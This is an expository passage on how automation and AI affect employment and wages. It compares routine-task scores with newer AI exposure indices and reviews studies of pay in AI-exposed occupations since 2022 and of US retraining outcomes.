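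Whether automation polarises employment depends partly on where bargaining power has placed the replaced workers in the pay scale. If a strong union has lifted assemblers into the middle of one country's pay scale, machines that replace them shrink the middle, and employment polarises. In a country where assemblers are among the lowest paid, the same machines shrink the bottom, and the workforce appears to move into better jobs.

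Technology can also change how occupations rank by pay. Haslberger's analysis suggests that industrial robots lowered the relative wages of routine manufacturing jobs, particularly in countries with strong employment protection for temporary workers. This makes later polarisation less likely, because the jobs move towards the bottom of the pay distribution before they disappear. The finding also contradicts the simple idea that stricter labour laws protect routine workers' pay from machines.

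Institutions seem to affect the pace of automation too. Research on the United States has found that recessions speed up the loss of routine jobs, as firms use them to reorganise. Rabensteiner and Guschanski (2025), in *Do recessions accelerate routine-biased technological change in Western Europe?*, found the opposite when they compared industries in 15 countries from 2003 to 2018 by how hard the 2008 financial crisis hit them. Annual growth in routine employment was about 2 percentage points higher in badly hit industries (90th percentile of severity) than in mildly hit ones (10th percentile). The badly hit industries also invested less, including in information technology.

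The two economists argue that labour market regulation helps explain the contrast. Routine employment fell more sharply where regulation was weaker, probably because recessions make it much cheaper to replace staff in those countries. (One sentence in their introduction reverses this relationship, but the abstract and the rest of their reasoning are consistent with it.) Where dismissing people stays expensive, weak demand and uncertainty may matter more, and firms put off buying new equipment.

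Parolin found that American unions hastened the loss of routine jobs, whereas stricter regulation in Europe seems to have slowed it during the crisis. These results are compatible because unions make machines more attractive when they raise wages, while laws that make dismissal expensive make it harder to profit from the machines. "Stronger institutions" is therefore too vague a category for predicting what automation will do. The European study measured jobs, not pay, so we can't tell from it whether the routine workers who kept their jobs in the crisis also kept their wages.

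### Tests that could tell the explanations apart

Any of these explanations could account for a fall in average pay in routine occupations, but they make different predictions about other things economists could observe, particularly inside firms.

| What to observe | Routine tasks lose value | Workers lose bargaining power | Machines replace high-rent jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay of non-routine workers with the same union, such as a factory's security guards | Little change | Falls | Little change if they keep their jobs |
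| Pay of routine workers who stay | Falls | Falls | Falls less than for those who are replaced |
| Number of routine jobs at the firm | Falls | Steady or rising | Falls |

The security guards are the most useful comparison. They do little routine work, so a fall in the price of routine tasks should barely affect them at first, but they lose as much as anyone if the union stops bargaining effectively. The comparison becomes less clear over time, because displaced machinists may apply for guards' jobs and push down their pay.

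A good study would need a change in bargaining power unrelated to technology. It could, for example, compare firms whose workers narrowly voted for a union with firms whose workers narrowly voted against one. These firms should be similar in other ways, including the machines they could use. Researchers could then see what happened to different workers as software became cheaper. The invented figures below show changes in pay over ten years, in log points.

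| | Non-routine workers | Routine workers |
|---|---|---|
| Union won the vote | 0 | −5 |
| Union lost the vote | −4 | −9 |

In this example, routine work lowers wages by 5 log points with or without a union, and losing the union vote lowers them by 4 whatever the job. The two effects add up to 9 log points for routine workers in firms where the union lost, and a regression that includes both causes would measure each correctly. If Acemoglu and Restrepo are right, routine workers in the unionised firms might lose 8 log points instead of 5, because their higher wages gave employers more reason to replace them. The union would then have saved these workers only 1 log point, compared with 4 for their non-routine colleagues.

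To find this out, researchers would have to follow workers after they left the firm. If they looked only at the staff who stayed, the union would seem to have protected routine workers' pay very well, because those who lost the most would be missing from the data. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest linking records of workers and employers to information on when each firm adopted new technology. These records would also show whether pay fell before the machines arrived, which would point to weaker bargaining, or only afterwards.

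Another approach is to estimate both explanations together in one economic model. *The Race Between Education, Technology, and Institutions* does this for the college premium. It adds minimum wages, unemployment and employers' monopsony power to the older model with two kinds of labour, and estimates the result separately on national and state data. In these estimates, minimum wages are central to how the premium changed, along with the supply of and demand for skills. Including the minimum wage also improves the model's predictions for data that were not used to fit it. However, the model would need at least a third group of workers, and a role for unions, to test the task view against the institutional one.

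## Does routine intensity still show which jobs machines can do?

Most of the studies so far rely on scores that describe what computers could do when a programmer had to write out every instruction. Autor and colleagues counted city driving and reading a scrawled cheque as non-routine. They noted in 2003 that pattern-recognition software, such as neural networks, had played little part in the spread of computers until then. Speech recognition at the time could pick out words and short phrases but could barely follow a conversation.

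### Learning from examples

A neural network doesn't need anyone to state the rules. To build software that reads handwritten digits on cheques, for example, a bank could collect 100,000 images and pay people to label each one.

1. The program turns an image into a grid of numbers that record how dark each spot is.
2. It combines these numbers using adjustable weights to get a score for each digit from 0 to 9, and picks the digit with the highest score.
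3. If it picks 1 and the label is 7, a training procedure shifts each weight slightly, in the direction that raises the score for 7 and lowers the score for 1.
4. After millions of these corrections, the program can read digits that were not in the collection.

The weights now contain something like a rule for recognising a 7, but nobody wrote it or could easily put it into words. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are much bigger neural networks that learn from text.

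Machines can usually still do a task if people can write down its rules, but they may now also be able to do tasks whose rules people can't write down. A high routine score is therefore still evidence that machines can do a job, but a low score is much weaker evidence that they can't than it was in 2003.

### Rating tasks for exposure

Economists now often use exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work a particular technology could do or speed up. The early ones are mostly of historical interest. In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as automatable or not, then trained a program to rate about 700. Michael Webb later compared the wording of patents with descriptions of job tasks, and Edward Felten and colleagues linked progress in AI to the abilities each job needs. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) reports a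 correlation of only 0.31 between Webb's and Felten's scores.

In 2024 Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published the ratings that most recent studies use. People and the language model GPT-4 judged whether a language model could halve the time each task takes, either alone or with additional software. Suppose an occupation has 20 tasks, and a language model could halve the time for 4 of them alone and for another 10 only with extra software. The occupation's exposure is 0.20 if we count only the first group, 0.70 if we count both, and 0.45 if we give the second group half weight. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) points out that actuaries and graphic designers score zero on the narrowest of these measures. Both are among the more exposed occupations on the paper's own index, which rates whether AI could learn tasks by trial and error.

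In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies*, Fan (2025) scored occupations separately for ordinary automation and AI. For each of 19,200 O\*NET tasks, Fan asked the language model GPT-4o to answer yes or no to whether robots, machines and computers without AI could do the task without human intervention, and then to whether AI could. An occupation's score for each technology is the share of its tasks that got a yes.

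| Occupation | Ordinary automation | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives and administrators | 0.03 | 0.28 |
| Electrical engineers | 0.19 | 0.71 |
| Economists and market researchers | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Licensed practical nurses | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Textile sewing machine operators | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Fan reports a strong correlation between the ordinary automation score and RTI but gives no coefficient. The chart shows averages for groups of occupations, which hides how much individual occupations differ from the pattern. Nurses are a reason for doubt, because it is hard to believe that machines without AI could do nearly as much of a nurse's work as a sewing machine operator's, and health and nursing aides rank near the bottom on RTI.

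GPT-4o may also have learned from its training text which jobs computers had already replaced. If so, its ratings partly reflect that history, and their agreement with RTI is weaker evidence that either score measures what machines could technically do.

### Where the rankings disagree

RTI combines routine cognitive work, such as clerical work, with routine manual work, such as factory work, but the two differ in their exposure to AI. Schaal used three language models to rate about 19,000 tasks, then regressed the resulting AI exposure index on nine older measures. On a scale from 0 to 2, the index rose by 0.047 for each standard deviation of routine cognitive work and fell by 0.044 for each standard deviation of routine manual work.

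These effects are small, and they are estimated with the other measures held constant, so they are not correlations. The same regression gives Felten's score a negative coefficient, even though *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) finds a correlation of 0.83 between that score and exposure to language models. Still, if clerical work raises AI exposure and factory work lowers it, a single correlation between RTI and AI exposure would average two opposite relationships and describe neither well.

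Clerks tend to score high on both routine intensity and AI exposure, because software can follow the rules of bookkeeping and language models can handle much of the paperwork that has no fixed rules. Sewing machine operators do repetitive factory work but have almost no exposure to AI in Fan's data.

The sharpest disagreement is over programmers. The task view counts programming as abstract work, which computers were supposed to make more valuable. Broady, Dunson and Barr (2026), in *Rethinking Automation Risk*, report that programming and writing rank high on a score based on what people use Microsoft's Copilot assistant for. Frey and Osborne had considered many of the highest-ranking occupations relatively safe. Broady and colleagues also cite Spotify's announcement that most of its developers no longer need to write code, only to review what AI has written.

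The measures fail in a different way for drivers. Bus and truck drivers have some of the lowest RTI scores, and physical work generally scores low on exposure to language models too, yet cars can now drive themselves. RTI is based on the assumption that someone must write the rules for driving, and language-model scores leave out cameras, sensors and steering.

Gao and Huang (2026), in *The atomic structure of work*, looked for the source of these disagreements in units smaller than the task. They used language models to split 1,961 work activities into 15,817 small steps. A plumber's visit, for example, includes reassuring the customer, finding the leak, cutting the pipe and collecting payment. On their exposure scale from 0 to 1, activities made up mainly of planning and design averaged 0.50, and those made up mainly of physical work with tools averaged 0.05. Frey and Osborne's ratings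 also put these two groups at opposite ends, but with physical work as the most exposed and planning and design as the least.

Occupations with higher 2013 ratings tended to involve less language-based work (a correlation of −0.40 across 618 occupations), so the older ratings are a poor guide to exposure to language models. The ranking reversed only partly, and Gao and Huang attribute some of that reversal to differences in what each set of ratings counts as automation.

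Schaal's index helps explain why the rankings changed. It averages four ratings of each task: how much people differ in their ability to do it, how much training data exists, how much it depends on knowledge people can't put into words, and whether human brains have a natural advantage at it. The third is essentially the 2003 test for non-routine work, and its ratings ran in the opposite direction to the other three, so a job could look safe by the old test but exposed by the newer ones.

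### Exposure has moved up the pay scale

Routine work in America was most common near the 30th percentile of occupational pay, whereas AI exposure generally rises with pay. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports correlations of 0.27 to 0.54 between AI-specific exposure scores and log median wages, depending on the score. Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025), in *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, also find that exposed workers earn more, though exposure predicts only a small part of the difference in pay.

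Whether exposed jobs pay well depends on what makes them exposed. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026) studied salaried graduates in India and found that a one-standard-deviation rise in an exposure score based on abilities was associated with 20 log points higher pay. Occupations exposed through routine, automatable tasks were not well paid.

Correlations between pay and AI exposure show which workers are exposed, but not how AI will affect their pay. Well-paid lawyers may earn even more if AI drafts their contracts, or less if clients can use it to draft their own. If AI lowered pay in proportion to exposure, it would narrow the gap between high and middle earners, so wages would not polarise as they did when computers replaced clerks.

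### Forty years of ordinary automation

Fan estimated the effect of ordinary automation on American wages from 1985 to 2019. Like Cortes, Fan limited the effect of selection by tracking people who stayed in the same occupation. In the occupations most exposed to automation, pay fell by 40 per cent and the share of employment fell by about 70 per cent, both relative to the least exposed occupations. Changes in the reward for education account for roughly a quarter of the wage effect.

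Fan explains the size of the wage effect by where displaced workers can go. When demand for an occupation falls, some people leave, and this limits the fall in pay for those who stay. The share of the potential pay cut that remains is

σ / (σ + ε)

where σ measures how strongly employers' demand for an occupation responds to its wage, and ε measures how readily workers move between occupations. Fan takes σ to be 1.34. If workers could move equally easily between any two occupations, ε would be about 3.1 and 30 per cent of the cut would remain. But a sewing machine operator is best suited to other kinds of machine work, which are being automated too. Allowing for this lowers ε to about 2.2 and raises the remaining share to nearly 40 per cent.

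These results support the view that automation lowered the relative pay of exposed work. But Fan, like Firpo and colleagues, adjusted only for each worker's own union status, so the estimate may include some effects of union decline.

The paper contains no comparable evidence for AI. Fan instead simulated an AI shock and chose its size to produce the same wage effect as ordinary automation, so the simulation can't show how much AI will lower anyone's pay. It can still show how workers might adjust, with those affected recovering about 25 per cent of their relative wage losses by changing occupation, compared with 20 per cent under ordinary automation.

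### From exposure to use

An employer may leave an exposed task to people because the software is expensive, mistakes are costly or nobody has reorganised the work. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) compared exposure ratings with actual use of Anthropic's AI models in 756 occupations. The correlation was 0.64 for Eloundou and colleagues' ratings and 0.69 for the best new version, so even the better ratings account for slightly less than half of the variation in use.

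Exposure also partly reflects other differences between workers and jobs. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, found that a one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of workers using AI. Adjusting for other characteristics reduced this to 5 points.

When employers do use AI, its effect on pay depends on which parts of the job it takes over. 凤凰网's *AI暂时还没抢走你的工作，但已经在冲击你的钱包* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC report, describes David Autor and Neil Thompson's comparison of two clerical occupations that computers changed over the past 40 years.

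| | Change in jobs | Change in wages |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | −32% | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | +175% | −13% |

Autor's explanation is that technology can take over either the simpler or the more expert parts of a job. If software does an accounting clerk's arithmetic and leaves the difficult queries, employers need fewer clerks but have to pay for more expertise. If scanners do the part of stock-keeping that used to take experience, more people can do the job and its pay falls. A score that counts only how many tasks a machine can do doesn't distinguish these cases. The distinction may also help explain why clerical wages rose in the same American areas where clerical jobs declined, though selection could account for some of the rise in accounting clerks' pay.

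### Pay in AI-exposed jobs since 2022

*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence that AI has lowered pay. It compares occupations within the same American industries or firms before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and covers only office-based sectors such as finance, information and professional services. The table shows the difference in pay associated with moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure to AI.

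| Measure of pay | Difference |
|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, government survey, 2025 | −4.9% |
| Wages in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% |
| Starting wages, 2026 | −10.8% |

The economists found no detectable change in employment. Wage losses were largest in junior positions, at about 7.5 per cent, and affected junior staff of all ages. The figures for starting wages are less certain because the data provider estimates many of them from job titles and other details, but the advertised wages don't have this problem. The results held after the economists adjusted for remote work and for shocks to particular industries and firms.

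Exposed workers also moved directly to another employer less often, by 2.8 percentage points a year, and their decisions to leave became less sensitive to pay. Azar and colleagues conclude that employers gained power to set wages. In the bargaining formula, this is a fall in workers' outside option. AI may also have made the work less valuable, and the fall in wages alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

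Other studies have found mixed results. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen's *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) used payroll records up to September 2025 and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds had fallen by 16 per cent in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones. Most of the adjustment was in employment rather than pay. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) found that exposure generally did not predict growth in job advertisements after controlling for industry and firm characteristics.

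The Dallas Fed reported in February 2026 that pay had grown faster in AI-exposed industries. According to Dallas Express, average weekly pay had risen by 7.5 per cent nationally since autumn 2022, by 8.5 per cent in the most exposed industries and by 16.7 per cent in computer systems design, where employment fell by 5 per cent.

Selection could produce this pattern, because average pay rises when firms cut junior jobs, even if nobody gets a raise. The Dallas Fed thinks experience is becoming more valuable in exposed work, which could also be true. Azar and colleagues compare occupations within an industry, which makes their comparison better suited to measuring the effect of exposure. They found that changes in workers' education, experience and demographics did not explain the lower pay.

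Apollo's *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (2026), a paper from an investment firm, also finds that wages have grown more slowly in occupations with heavy AI use, by 6.7 percentage points since 2023. But only 11 of its 321 occupations count as highly exposed, and 凤凰网 quotes Ben Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute as saying that the sample is too small to be convincing. Zipperer also notes that if AI makes software cheaper, firms may spend the savings on other workers. Pay in exposed occupations would then fall behind partly because pay elsewhere had risen. Daron Acemoglu sees no convincing evidence yet that AI has significantly affected wages in any industry or group.

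Older automation scores still have some value. Broady and colleagues found that between 2019 and 2024, employment did worse in occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated at high or moderate risk than in those rated at low risk. Occupations with high AI scores gained jobs and pay. However, wages rose in all the risk groups, and the pandemic occurred during this period, so the findings offer only modest support for using older scores to predict employment and almost none for using them to predict pay.

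### Using routine scores to judge retraining

Researchers still use RTI to measure exposure to automation. Jacobs and Canedy (2026), in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, examined 23 million records from the main federal programme of job-search help and retraining, mostly from 2017 to 2023. They scored each participant's outcome as

index = 0.5 × wage change + 0.25 × fall in routine cognitive work + 0.25 × fall in routine manual work

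with each part scaled from −1 to 1. A participant who returns to the same job at the same pay scores zero.

The median score was 0.01. Where the records included enough detail, 27 per cent of participants returned to the same occupation and 45 per cent to the same industry. Most of the gains came from higher wages, and participants moved only very slightly towards less routine work. Apprenticeships had the best results, but only about 5 per cent of participants received any retraining.

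Missing data limits these findings. In a summary based on a tenth of the records, only about 1 per cent of periods of participation (22,972) had the pay and occupation details needed to calculate the index. Few participants moved into less routine work, but the study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether even fewer would have moved without the programme.

The study measures whether people left work that older kinds of software could do, not whether their new jobs are safe from AI. Suppose a data-entry clerk becomes a copywriter at the same pay, with routine cognitive work falling by 0.6 and routine manual work by 0.2. The index is 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20, which counts as a clear success, even though writing is among the work most exposed to language models. Jacobs and Canedy acknowledge this problem but kept RTI because AI had little effect on the labour market before 2023, the programme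 rarely places people in the well-paid sectors where AI exposure is concentrated, and exposure doesn't show whether AI will replace workers or make them more productive.

Those are good reasons to use RTI to judge what happened to participants before 2023, but weaker reasons to use it to choose what today's clerks should train for. A training agency would also need to know whether employers are adopting AI in the new occupation, which parts of the work it takes over, and how pay for new hires has changed.
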